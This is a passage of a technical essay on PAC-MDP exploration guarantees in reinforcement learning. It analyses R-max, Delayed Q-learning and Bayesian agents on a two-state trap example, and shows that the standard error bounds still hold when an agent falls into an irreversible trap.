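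Kakade first considers asking the agent to maximize its total reward over the run. If the agent knows the probability distribution from which its MDP was drawn, there is a strategy that maximizes expected total reward, and any exploration is part of that strategy. But computing it is feasible only in special cases, such as MDPs with one state. If the agent doesn't know the distribution, it is less clear what "optimal" should mean. One could look for an algorithm that does well even when a malicious opponent picks the MDP after seeing the algorithm, but Kakade expects this to give relatively weak guarantees. Kakade also considers it unreasonable to expect an agent to find an optimal policy for a run of a given length when that run is its only source of data. A horizon shorter than the run gives the agent a more modest goal.

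Kakade's caveat about the states that the agent "happens to visit" matters because the agent's choices affect which states it visits. In an MDP without traps, the guarantee is much stronger when it covers every visited state instead of only the halting state, since an agent that keeps moving must learn to act well almost everywhere it goes. But if the agent plays b on its first step, the additional states are all Pit.

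The definition also sets no deadline for the errors. Strehl and Littman explain that this is unavoidable, because an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of the MDP. If Home had a one-in-a-million chance per step of leading to a new region, the agent would typically spend about a million steps at Home before reaching that region, and it would then make mistakes there as it learned. The reset in Fiechter's model avoids this difficulty, and in Kearns and Singh's model the agent needs a good policy from only one state. A PAC-MDP agent also doesn't have to know when it has started to act well, whereas E3 needs to know this in order to halt.

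### Average loss

Kakade's count uses expected values. It says how well the agent should do from each state onward, given its policy, but not what the agent receives. Strehl and Littman therefore introduced average loss in 2005, as a measure based on actual rewards. For a run of H steps, the loss at step t is

V*(sₜ) − (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(H−t) r_H)

and the average loss is the mean of these H amounts. A learner meets this standard if, for some H that is polynomial in the usual quantities, its average loss over H steps is below ε with probability at least 1−δ.

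Strehl and Littman show that every PAC-MDP algorithm meets the average-loss criterion. Their argument separates the steps at which the agent's policy is near-optimal from those at which it isn't. Each step of the second kind adds a loss of at most 1/(1−γ), and the number of such steps is bounded, so their contribution to the average becomes negligible over a long enough run. For example, if there are 437 such steps and the maximum value is 100, they add at most 1 to the average loss over 43,700 steps. At the other steps, the expected loss is small, and chance deviations from it largely cancel out over a long run.

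The measure uses the rewards the agent actually receives, but it subtracts them from V* at the state the agent has reached. In Home and Pit, the agent that plays b first has a loss of 80 at the first step and 0 at every later step, so its average loss over H steps is 80/H. This is 0.008 over 10,000 steps and tends to 0 as the run gets longer. An agent that waits at Home forever has an average loss of 80, however long the run.

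An agent that plays optimally from the start has a higher average loss than the fallen one. V*(Home) includes rewards forever, but the sum of actual rewards stops at step H, so even the best agent appears to fall short near the end of the run. For "always a", these end effects add up to about 7,920, giving an average loss of 0.79 over 10,000 steps. This is about 100 times the figure for the agent in Pit, where there is no future reward to cut off. Strehl and Littman require H to be much larger than 1/(1−γ), and the difference disappears as H grows, so average loss does not distinguish the two agents in the limit.

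A bound on average loss has been described as a guarantee on the learner's actual return compared with that of an optimal agent. In this comparison, the optimal agent restarts from the learner's current state at every step instead of following its own trajectory.

### The case for the definition

Strehl and colleagues believe that Kakade's definition "captures the essence of measuring learning". It counts how often the agent acts poorly, and a fast learner is one that does so as few times as possible. The example of the two regions supports this view. Suppose two copies of the same program choose their first action by tossing a coin, and one enters the rich region while the other enters the poor one. Each then learns its own region equally quickly. They look almost the same when measured from the current state, whereas measuring from the start would make one look like an excellent learner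 and the other a hopeless one. Measuring from the current state is therefore right if the purpose is to compare learning algorithms and not the luck of individual runs.

The definition also requires few assumptions about the environment. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) recommends it as widely applicable because it avoids three assumptions that other guarantees rely on: that the agent can reach every state, that it has a reset, or that it can sample all state-action pairs in parallel. Strehl and colleagues add that their bounds don't contain a mixing time or a diameter. The diameter is the average time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the quickest route, for the pair of states where this takes longest. Both quantities may be hard to determine in advance, and in an MDP with a trap the diameter is infinite, so a bound that contained it would give no guarantee.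 A PAC-MDP bound still applies there and still requires the agent to learn whatever is worth learning inside the trap.

Finally, algorithms can satisfy the definition. Strehl and colleagues, like Kakade, regard maximizing expected reward over a known distribution of MDPs as tractable only in special cases. Acting near-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps is a weaker goal, and several algorithms provably achieve it without needing such a distribution.

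One objection is that a standard designed to ignore bad luck measures too little of what the agent loses while learning. Jamieson makes a similar point in lecture slides from 2026 about another kind of PAC guarantee, where the learner practices in episodes and only the quality of its final policy matters, so "playing bad policies is fine" during training. Kakade's definition is stricter in that it counts every bad step, whenever it happens. But it counts each one the same, whether the agent wastes a moment or gives up everything it could have earned.

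The argument from luck also gives a fresh start to agents whose own design led them into the trap. The variant of R-max that always plays b first enters Pit because of its design, not chance, but it is treated the same as an agent that had no way of knowing better. A current-state measure cannot distinguish between the two because it depends only on what is still achievable, not on how the agent got there.

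How much a fresh start conceals depends on whether the agent can go back. In a communicating MDP with diameter D, an agent in a poor state can return to any better state in at most D steps on average and then act optimally. With rewards between 0 and 1, it misses at most 1 per step on the way. The best achievable values of any two states therefore differ by at most D:

V*(s′) ≥ V*(s) − D

If D is 5 and γ is 0.99, a mistake can lower the benchmark by at most 5, out of a maximum value of 100, so measuring from the current state hides little of the loss from any single mistake. In Home and Pit, however, the agent has no way back, so the benchmark drops by the full 80.

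## Why do the proofs hold when mistakes cannot be undone?

The proofs behind PAC-MDP guarantees limit how often an agent can try something it has not yet learned about, and no step requires the agent to return to a state it has left. An agent that falls into a trap can no longer try anything outside it, so it has fewer chances to make errors than the proof allows.

### How R-max chooses its actions

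The version of R-max that Strehl and colleagues analyze keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state-action pair. This is an estimate of the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Every Q(s, a) starts at 1/(1−γ), the highest value that any policy could achieve.
2. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest Q. A fixed rule settles ties.
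3. If the agent has tried this pair fewer than m times, it records the reward and the next state.
4. When a pair reaches m tries, it becomes known. The agent then recomputes Q for all known pairs, while unknown pairs keep the value 1/(1−γ).

In step 4, the agent solves this equation for all known pairs together:

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here R̂(s, a) is the average of the m recorded rewards, and T̂(s′|s, a) is the share of the m tries that led to state s′. The sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. R-max does not use data from later tries of a known pair.

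The threshold m must be large enough that, with high probability, every policy has nearly the same value under the estimated rewards and transition probabilities as under the true ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, m is S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴), which is 200 million for two states (S = 2), γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.

R-max follows a single plan and never decides explicitly whether to explore. It assigns unknown pairs the highest possible value, so the best plan leads to them whenever they are close enough. E3 switches between a plan for exploring and a plan for collecting reward. Kakade explains why this difference matters for the error count, which measures the value of what the agent actually does. That value is directly connected to the value of the agent's computed policy when there is a single plan, but not when the agent switches between two.

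### R-max in Home and Pit

Both actions at Home start with a Q-value of 100, so the first move depends on the tie-breaking rule. Under a rule that favors b, the agent's first step takes it into the trap and is its only error.

Suppose instead that the rule picks a for as long as the tie lasts. The agent receives 0.8 on each try and stays at Home. After m tries, a becomes known and the agent computes

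Q(Home, a) = 0.8 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.8

Action b still has a Q of 100, so the agent plays b and falls into Pit.

In the model, 99.8 is the value of playing a once more and then switching to b. This is far above 80, the value of a to an agent that keeps playing it. Even if a gave a reward of 0.99, its Q would be only 99.99 and the agent would still switch. By the time it switches, the agent has played a about 200 million times without harm. Like the agent that played a for a million steps before b, it makes 437 errors, all at the end of its time at Home.

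In Pit, the agent finds two new actions with a Q of 100 each. It tries one of them m times, which lowers that action's Q to 0.99 × 100 = 99, and then tries the other m times. Once both are known, their Q values drop to 0. The agent has taken about 400 million steps to learn that it can earn no reward in Pit. None of these steps counts as an error, because V*(Pit) is 0.

Q(Home, b) stays at 100 forever because the agent has tried b only once, and R-max ignores its data on a state-action pair until the agent has tried it m times. The agent would have to fall 200 million times before its model included the fall. In a deterministic MDP, as Kakade notes, one try is enough to learn a pair exactly, so m can be 1. The agent would then record the fall correctly, but only after it was already in Pit.

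The outcome depends on the starting value of b. Strehl and colleagues allow lower starting values, as long as each is at least the true optimal value of its state-action pair. If b started at 50, the agent would never play it, because the Q of a would be 80 after m tries. But somebody would have to know in advance that b is worth no more than 50.

### The explore-or-exploit lemma

Kakade proves that R-max makes few errors in every MDP by comparing the real MDP with an imaginary one, the induced MDP. The induced MDP has the same rewards and transitions as the real one wherever the agent's knowledge is good enough, and gives the highest possible reward forever everywhere else. Kakade classifies states as known or unknown, while Strehl and colleagues classify state-action pairs. In their version, an unknown pair leads to an extra state that the agent cannot leave and that is worth exactly the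 pair's current Q.

R-max plans in an estimated copy of the induced MDP. Suppose for now that the estimates are exact, so that the planned policy π is optimal in the induced MDP. Let P be the probability of an escape event, in which an agent following π from its current state s in the real MDP tries an unknown pair within the horizon.

Kakade's lemma consists of two inequalities:

- Every policy is worth at least as much in the induced MDP as in the real one. The two differ only at unknown pairs, where the induced MDP gives the maximum.
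- A policy is worth at most P/(1−γ) less in the real MDP than in the induced one, leaving aside rewards beyond the horizon. The two MDPs are identical until the agent tries an unknown pair. This happens with probability P, and the agent can then lose at most 1/(1−γ).

Write V for values in the real MDP and W for values in the induced one, and let π* be the policy that is optimal in the real MDP. Then

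V^π(s) ≥ W^π(s) − P/(1−γ) ≥ W^π*(s) − P/(1−γ) ≥ V*(s) − P/(1−γ)

The first step uses the second inequality, the middle step holds because π is optimal in the induced MDP, and the last step uses the first inequality. So if π is much worse than optimal from s, P must be large. At γ = 0.99, a shortfall of more than 1 requires more than a 1% chance of an escape event within the horizon. The agent therefore either acts near-optimally from its current state or has a non-negligible chance of trying something unknown soon.

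### Counting the bad steps

Each escape event adds one try to some unknown pair. After m tries, the pair becomes known and stays known. With SA pairs, a run of any length has at most SAm escape events.

A bad step begins a stretch of H steps, where H is the horizon, with at least a minimum chance of an escape event. The proof treats each such stretch as the toss of a weighted coin, where heads stands for an escape event. If heads comes up at least 1% of the time and can come up only SAm times in total, then with high probability the number of tosses is on the order of 100 × SAm. Each toss accounts for at most H bad steps. The total number of bad steps is therefore on the order of

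SAm × H / (ε(1−γ))

For two states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is 4 × (2 × 10⁸) × 100 × 100 = 8 × 10¹² without constants and logarithms, which is the R-max figure in the earlier table of bounds. The allowed failure probability δ covers runs where the estimates are misleading or the coin lands on tails unusually often.

An escape event is not always an error. The agent plays action a for the first 200 million steps, and each of these is an escape event because a is not yet known. The lemma gives no useful bound on the shortfall at these steps, so the proof allows all of them to be errors, although only the last few hundred are.

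### What a trap changes in the proof

Once the agent is in a trap, no policy can take it to a state-action pair outside, so the probability P depends only on the unknown pairs inside the trap. When the agent has learned about these too, P is 0, and the lemma gives V^π(s) ≥ V*(s), up to estimation error.

This is true because both sides of the inequality refer to the same state s. The lemma compares the planned policy with other policies from s, and every policy has value 0 from Pit. If the right side were V*(Home), the last step of the lemma would fail, because the values of policies from Pit do not determine what the agent could have earned at Home.

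The pairs left behind at Home may stay unknown forever, but the bound still holds because the proof only needs each pair to produce at most m escape events. Kakade says explicitly that the pairs do not all have to become known. A fall rules out some of the escape events the proof allows, which leaves the total further below the limit. In Home and Pit, that limit is 4m. The agent that plays b first has one escape event at Home and 2m in Pit, and the other 2m − 1 can never happen. The agent that plays a first has 3m + 1.

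The coin-tossing argument works in the same way. A toss happens only when the agent takes a bad step, so if the tosses stop, the agent makes no more errors. The argument therefore doesn't need the tosses to continue until the agent has learned everything.

Traps complicate the proof's estimation step. Suppose Home also has the risky action described earlier, which gives a reward of 0.8 but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dropping the agent into Pit. If the agent tries this action m times and is still at Home, it has recorded no falls, so it estimates the risk at exactly 0. An agent that has observed a fall is already in Pit. The data available at Home are therefore biased, and the m tries are not independent draws from the true probabilities.

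Strehl and colleagues note that the result of one try may prevent later tries of the same state-action pair, but they show that the usual bounds on sampling error still hold. The chance that the agent completes all m tries and sees a particular sequence of results is no greater than the chance of that sequence in m independent draws. A misleading record of m tries is therefore no more likely than it would be with independent data.

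For the risky action, the chance of 200 million tries without a fall is about e^(−20,000), so the agent will almost surely fall before the pair becomes known. If the risk were 1 in a billion, the agent would have an 82% chance of surviving all its tries. It would then treat the action as risk-free, but always taking it would lower the value by less than 0.00001, so the mistaken estimate would not lead to an error. The proof holds in both cases. Large risks put the agent in the trap before its model is complete, and risks small enough to go undetected hardly affect the discounted value.

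### The general theorem

Strehl and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem that covers R-max and any other algorithm that keeps a Q-value for every state-action pair and always takes the action with the highest value. Whoever proves the guarantee may define "known" in any way that depends only on the agent's history, as long as the set of known pairs changes only when some Q-value changes or an escape event occurs.

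Let Vₜ(s) be the highest Q in state s at time t, and let πₜ be the policy of always taking the action that has the highest Q at that time. With probability at least 1−δ, three conditions must hold for all states and timesteps:

- **Optimism:** Vₜ(s) is at least V*(s) − ε.
- **Accuracy:** Vₜ(s) is at most ε above the value of πₜ in the induced MDP.
- **A limited number of surprises:** the number of changes to Q values plus the number of escape events never exceeds some limit ζ.

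The theorem then guarantees that in any MDP, with probability at least 1−2δ, the agent's policy is within 4ε of optimal from its current state on all but about ζ/(ε(1−γ)²) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Optimism, accuracy, the cut-off at the horizon and the small remaining chance of a surprise each account for one ε of the 4ε.

R-max meets all three conditions. Unknown pairs start at the highest possible value, so Vₜ is not too low. After m tries, the estimates are accurate enough. The surprises are recomputations, which happen only when a pair becomes known, and escape events, of which there are at most SAm.

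No condition requires the agent to be able to reach any particular state, and an unknown state-action pair that the agent can no longer reach cannot violate the conditions. Its Q stays at the optimistic starting value. It satisfies the accuracy condition automatically, since the induced MDP gives an unknown pair exactly the value of its Q. It also produces no more surprises, because the agent never tries it again.

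### Delayed Q-learning

R-max stores estimates of the transition probabilities, but an algorithm does not need such a model to tolerate traps. The same theorem applies to Delayed Q-learning, which has no model. Strehl and colleagues, who introduced Delayed Q-learning in 2006, emphasize that it learns from "a single continuous thread of experience", without resets.

The algorithm has two parameters, a batch size m and a small margin ε₁:

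1. Every Q(s, a) starts at 1/(1−γ). Each pair also has a flag called LEARN, which starts as true.
2. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest Q.
3. If the pair's flag is true, the agent records a sample, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward, s′ the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there.
4. After m samples of a pair, the agent attempts an update. If the average of the samples is at least 2ε₁ below Q(s, a), the agent replaces Q(s, a) with the average plus ε₁. Otherwise it leaves Q(s, a) alone. Either way, it discards the samples and begins a new batch.
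5. If an attempt fails and no Q of any pair has changed since the batch began, the flag becomes false and the agent stops collecting samples for that pair. A later change to any Q makes the flag true again, since the new value may affect this pair as well.

Ordinary Q-learning changes an estimate after every step. Waiting for m samples averages out much of the randomness, and adding ε₁ to the average keeps the estimate optimistic. Every successful update lowers a Q-value by at least ε₁, and no Q-value can fall below 0, so each pair can have at most 1/(ε₁(1−γ)) successful updates. A pair whose flag is false gets another attempt only after a successful update of some pair, so the number of attempts is limited too.

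In their proof, Strehl and colleagues call a state-action pair known if its Q-value is at most 3ε₁ above the expected value of a new sample. The agent cannot check this, because the expected value depends on the true rewards and transition probabilities. But the theorem doesn't require the agent to identify the known pairs.

The optimism condition holds because, with high probability, each average is less than ε₁ too low, and the added ε₁ makes up for this, so no Q falls below its pair's optimal value. The accuracy condition holds because the Q of a known pair can be too high by up to 3ε₁ at each step, which adds up to at most 3ε₁/(1−γ) over the discounted future. Setting ε₁ to ε(1−γ)/3 makes this bound equal to ε.

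If the agent tries an unknown pair, a successful update corrects the overestimate within 2m more tries of that pair. The number of successful updates is limited, so the number of surprises is at most (2m + 1)SA/(ε₁(1−γ)). The 2m refers to tries of the pair, not timesteps, so the proof still holds if the agent can never return to the pair and the correction never happens.

In Home and Pit, with γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the batch-size formula gives m ≈ 7.7 billion, and ε₁ ≈ 0.0033. If the agent breaks ties in favor of action a, it tries a first. Every sample is 0.8 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.8, so after m tries the agent lowers Q(Home, a) to about 99.803. Q(Home, b) is still 100, so the agent plays b and falls into Pit. Like R-max, it makes 437 errors.

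Learning in Pit then takes much longer than with R-max. The first batch for each action lowers its Q from 100 to about 99, and each later batch lowers it by roughly another 1%. After 568 successful updates of each action, the Q values are about 0.67, too low for further attempts to succeed. This takes nearly 9 trillion steps, or about 100 days at a million steps per second. Throughout, the agent's estimates are wrong and it keeps encountering surprises, but it makes no errors because no better action is available.

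At Home, action b has been sampled once, and an update would need 7.7 billion samples. Its Q-value is 100, although its true value is 0. This overestimate is far larger than any that remains in Pit, but it doesn't affect how the agent behaves in Pit.

Strehl and colleagues call optimism "useful for safe exploration" because an agent learns a lot from trying an action whose estimated Q is much too high. This is a sound way to find and correct overestimates in an environment where the agent can try again. In Home and Pit, the action with the largest overestimate is b.

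Zehfroosh and Tanner (2020), in *A Hybrid PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, apply the general theorem to a combination of R-max and Delayed Q-learning. Their proof counts a state-action pair as known if it meets either algorithm's definition, and their bound is the smaller of the bounds they give for the two. They introduce PAC guarantees as showing how soon an algorithm will converge to the near-optimal policy, but their theorem is weaker than that, because it covers "an arbitrary MDP" and compares the agent only with the best policy from its current state.

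### Why hard environments let the agent out

The proofs above give upper bounds on the number of errors. To prove a lower bound, researchers construct an environment in which every algorithm makes many errors. They deliberately leave traps out of these environments, though one would expect to find them there if traps were hard by this measure.

The proofs hold because an agent in an absorbing state counts as acting optimally, whatever it does. Kakade had to work around this in a proof from 2003. The environment in the proof has one rewarding state. In every other state, a single action has a small chance of leading there, and all other actions leave the agent where it is, so an agent needs many tries to find the right action. If the rewarding state were absorbing, the agent would have to reach it only once. After that, Kakade writes, "trivially, an optimal policy is executed". Kakade therefore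 gives the agent a small chance of leaving the rewarding state for a random other one, so that in a long enough run it has to find the right action in every state. The same reasoning applies to an absorbing state without reward.

Kakade's lower bound for deterministic MDPs uses a chain of states with a reward at the far end. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and all the others send it back to the beginning. The agent may have to try every action in every state, and after each wrong one it must walk back to where it was. If wrong actions instead led to a state it could not leave, the agent could make only one wrong choice.

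Strehl and colleagues use a similar design in their 2009 lower bound. Each action leads to a good or a bad state, and from either one the agent moves to a new decision at the next step. In Lattimore and Hutter's construction, the agent stays in the good or bad state longer. They call these states "almost completely absorbing". At γ = 0.99, the agent has about a 1% chance of leaving at each step, so a stay lasts about 100 steps. The agent then returns to the waiting state and faces the same choice again.

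If the good and bad states were fully absorbing, the agent would choose only once. It could make one error at that choice and, on average, about 100 errors in the waiting state beforehand. Adding more actions or demanding greater accuracy would not increase these numbers. If the agent can leave the good and bad states, the lower-bound formula gives 8 million errors for four states, two actions and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

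The environments that produce the most errors are therefore ones in which the agent can recover from each error, and the individual errors can be fairly mild. In Lattimore and Hutter's MDP at ε = 1, choosing wrongly once and acting optimally afterwards lowers the agent's value by about 8 points, compared with 80 for falling into Pit.

### Do the guarantees need ergodicity?

Moldovan and Abbeel appear to contradict this. They write that the "efficient exploration guarantees" of almost all methods "cease to hold" when an MDP is not ergodic, by which they mean not communicating. Their examples of provably efficient exploration include the papers on E3 and R-max and Strehl and Littman's 2005 paper.

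The statement is correct for E3's average-reward guarantee, which does not cover Home and Pit, and for bounds that contain the diameter, which is infinite there. It is less clearly correct for the original R-max guarantee, which still holds in Home and Pit, although every agent meets its benchmark there.

E3's discounted guarantee and the PAC-MDP bounds for R-max and Delayed Q-learning hold without any assumption about which states the agent can reach.

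Moldovan and Abbeel are right, however, that the guarantees lose most of their practical value. In a communicating MDP, the diameter limits how much a mistake can lower the benchmark, but it does not limit the drop from V*(Home) to V*(Pit). In Pit, the PAC-MDP condition at ε = 1 requires the agent's value to be at least −1, which is true of any behavior. In Moldovan and Abbeel's experiments, an adapted version of R-max gets stuck before it has seen the whole map, an outcome that a PAC-MDP bound allows.

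Return paths do matter for an algorithm that must also stay out of danger. The bound in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) grows with a "communication time", which reflects how long the agent takes to get from one state to another.

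## Must a PAC-MDP learner enter the trap?

In Home and Pit, every PAC-MDP algorithm falls into Pit with probability at least 1−δ, however it explores. This is because a second MDP looks exactly like Home and Pit until the agent plays b, and b is the right action there.

### Two worlds

Call Home and Pit World 1. In World 2, action a still gives 0.8 and keeps the agent at Home, and b still gives 0 and takes it to an absorbing state. But in that state, which we can call Summit, both actions give a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 as before, World 2 has

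V*(Home) = 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99

An agent that always plays a has a value of 80, so in World 2 it is 19 short at every step.

Consider first a deterministic algorithm, which always responds to the same history with the same action.

1. As long as the agent plays a, it receives 0.8 and stays at Home in both worlds. It also starts with the same information in both: two states, two actions and γ.
2. The algorithm therefore acts identically in the two worlds until it plays b.
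3. If it never plays b, it makes an error at every step in World 2, so it is not PAC-MDP.
4. A deterministic PAC-MDP algorithm must therefore play b at some step in World 2. It plays b at the same step in World 1 and falls into Pit.

The agent cannot put off playing b for long. If it plays a for k more steps and then b, its shortfall in World 2 is 19 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ), which exceeds 1 when k is at least 6. So if it plays a for n steps before b, it makes n − 5 errors there, for n of 6 or more. If its guarantee allows B errors, it has to play b by step B + 6. A PAC-MDP guarantee sets no general deadline for errors, but here the guarantee for World 2 limits how long the agent can avoid the trap in World 1.

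Now suppose the algorithm makes random choices, and let q be the probability that it never plays b. This probability is the same in both worlds, again because the agent cannot tell them apart. Let pₜ be the chance that the agent will ever play b, given that it has not done so before step t:

pₜ = 1 − q / P(no b before step t)

If q is above 0, the denominator shrinks toward q as t grows, so pₜ tends to 0. In World 2 the agent's value at step t is at most 80 + 19pₜ, so its shortfall is at least 19(1 − pₜ). Once pₜ is below 18/19, every step is an error, so runs where the agent never plays b contain infinitely many errors. A PAC-MDP algorithm may exceed its error bound with probability at most δ, so q is at most δ. The agent therefore plays b with probability at least 1−δ in World 2, and hence in World 1.

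For example, suppose the agent plays a at step 1 and then plays b with probability 1/t² at each step t. On half of all runs, it never plays b. If it has not yet played b by step t, the chance that it ever will is 1/t, so its shortfall in World 2 is at least 9.5 at step 2 and approaches 19. This agent is not PAC-MDP. If it instead plays b with probability 1/t, the chance that it is still at Home after t steps is 1/t. In World 2, it makes more than 1/δ errors with probability at most δ, which meets the PAC-MDP standard, but in World 1 it is certain to fall into the trap eventually.

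A stricter guarantee makes the agent more likely to fall into the trap. At δ = 0.05 it falls in on at least 95% of runs, and at δ = 0.001 on at least 99.9%. Adding harmless actions at Home doesn't help, since the same argument applies to whichever action leads to the trap.

### The cautious agent fails the test

The table compares an agent that always plays a with one that plays b first.

| Agent | Value in World 1 (best: 80) | Errors in World 1 | Value in World 2 (best: 99) | Errors in World 2 |
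|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 80 | 0 | 80 | No limit |
| b first | 0 | 1 | 99 | 0 |

The agent that plays b first passes the PAC-MDP test in both worlds, although it loses 80 points in one of them. The cautious agent fails the test, even though it never loses more than 19 points.

Measuring both agents from the start would reverse this ranking by worst-case loss, but no algorithm could do well in both worlds. Let n be the number of steps before the agent plays b, and let x be the expected value of 0.99ⁿ, counting it as 0 if the agent never plays b. Measured from the start, the agent is 80x points short in World 1 and 19(1 − x) points short in World 2. The larger of these is smallest when x = 19/99, where both are about 15.4, so every algorithm is at least 15 points short in one of the worlds.

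Irreversibility is therefore an obstacle to near-optimal return from the start, in addition to discounting, which Strehl and Littman blame. The agent learns nothing about b however long it waits at Home, and the only informative action cannot be undone.

Similar arguments apply without traps. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the term "confusing models" for alternative environments that a learner cannot distinguish from the true one while it plays only the true one's optimal actions. To do well in all of these environments, a learner must sometimes leave the best route it knows to rule out the alternatives. In a communicating MDP, it can come back after each such test, but in World 1 it cannot come back after trying b once.

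### What would a Bayesian do?

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the possible worlds and maximizes its expected value. Suppose it gives World 1 probability p and World 2 probability 1 − p. Playing b is worth 99(1 − p) on average and always playing a is worth 80, so the agent plays b only if

p < 19/99 ≈ 0.19

Playing a never changes p, because it has the same result in both worlds. A Bayesian that doesn't play b on its first step will therefore never play it. This happens at p = 0.5, for instance, where b is worth 49.5 and a is worth 80. A PAC-MDP learner must play b with probability at least 1−δ whatever p is, even if its designer is 99.9% sure that the learner is in World 1, in which case b is worth about 0.1 on average.

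A Bayesian with p above 0.19 is therefore not PAC-MDP. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* notes more generally that a Bayes-optimal agent may ignore some state-action pairs, so its behavior is not guaranteed to converge to the optimum. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) proposes a different standard for such agents, PAC-BAMDP, which compares the learner with the best Bayesian policy rather than the "utopic" policy of an agent that knows the true MDP. By this standard, a Bayesian that stays at Home at p = 0.5 makes no errors in either world.

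The Bayesian's caution is only as good as its prior, the probabilities it starts with. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent whose prior gives some weight to every computable environment. They scale values between 0 and 1. For any computable policy π and any ε > 0, they construct a prior under which AIXI follows π for as long as π's expected value stays above ε. This prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π and gives a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. With ε = 0.1, this environment keeps about 91% of the weight, because nothing the agent sees while following π is evidence against it.

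Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior". It can keep an agent out of Pit, but it can also keep one on an action that gives 0.2 when another harmless action gives 0.8. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to any Bayesian mixture over the same class of environments. The result shows that giving every environment some weight is not enough to make a Bayesian agent explore, but it doesn't show that a reasonable prior would have this effect, because the prior is chosen to suit π.

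A Bayesian agent may also stop exploring when there is no trap. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to that time never coming, and γ is 0.9. With values scaled to at most 1, trying the second action at the first step is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, a further try is worth less than 0.46, so it gives up for good. A failed try loses only one step's reward, but by giving up the agent risks missing a reward of 1 at every step from some point on.

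The threshold of 19/99 matters only to an agent that assigns a value to p. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent that could be in a risky world or a safe one, where one action has some chance of giving a reward of −1000. The agent does not assign probabilities to the two worlds, and judges each action by its worst case across them. In the Home and Pit example, the worst case is 80 for a and 0 for b, so an agent using this rule stays at Home. A Bayesian agent with a high enough p also stays, but has to commit to that p beforehand.

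### Heaven and hell

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) describes an earlier pair of worlds. In each, the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where it receives a reward of 1 at every step, or to hell, where it receives 0. The action that leads to heaven in one world leads to hell in the other, so no agent can come close to the best total reward in both.

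In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter points out that both environments are deterministic MDPs, so PAC-MDP guarantees cover them. But every algorithm meets the PAC-MDP standard in both, since the only possible error is the first action. Hutter's agent has no safe option and can only guess, whereas the agent at Home has a safe option worth 80, which the PAC-MDP standard requires it to give up.

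Hutter responds to the example by counting wrong decisions along the agent's own history, much as Kakade did three years later. Hutter calls this "fairer" to an agent that had too little information to choose correctly, and proposes that the share of wrong decisions should tend to zero. This standard is weaker than a polynomial limit on their number.

Other work by Hutter studies which sets of environments allow a single agent to do well from the start in all of them. A policy is "self-optimizing" if its average value converges to the optimum in every environment in the set. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* shows that such policies exist for ergodic MDPs but not for every set. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, by Ryabko and Hutter, attributes the difficulty to traps, at least for countable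 sets. A self-optimizing policy exists for such a set if the best value remains achievable after any finite sequence of actions, a condition that World 1 violates. The later paper *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) adds that this condition is not necessary.

### Asymptotic optimality

Asymptotic optimality is a standard related to PAC-MDP, but it sets no numerical limit on errors. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall from the optimal value V* tends to 0 in every environment of a given class, and weakly so if only its average shortfall does. By both standards, as under a PAC-MDP guarantee, an agent trapped in "hell" counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter describe this as a seemingly unavoidable consequence of learning in non-ergodic environments,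 and cite the "currently fashionable PAC algorithms" as another example.

Their main negative theorem is that, with a computable discount function, no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. The proof also uses two worlds. In the first, "up" gives 0.5 and "down" gives 0, so an agent that becomes optimal there must eventually stop playing long runs of down. The second world is identical except that, after that point, a long enough run of downs (29 steps at γ = 0.99) unlocks a reward of 1 for every later down. The agent never discovers this, so it stays well below the optimum.

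Neither of these worlds contains a trap, and the agent could unlock the prize at any time. But infinitely many such prizes are possible, so it can never finish looking for them. A PAC-MDP learner has an easier task because it sees its current state and the number of states is finite. It would see progress toward a hidden prize as a change of state, and it can learn enough about each action from a limited number of tries.

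The theorem doesn't apply to agents that act randomly. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) prove in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that their agent Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its effective horizon stays bounded. Inq explores more when it expects to learn more. An agent that acts randomly can explore infinitely often even if its probability of exploring tends to 0, as with the probability of 1/t above.

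The same three researchers showed in 2020 what this means for traps. Their theorem has two assumptions:

- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.
- The true environment has "no heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1.

Then for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent eventually loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated".

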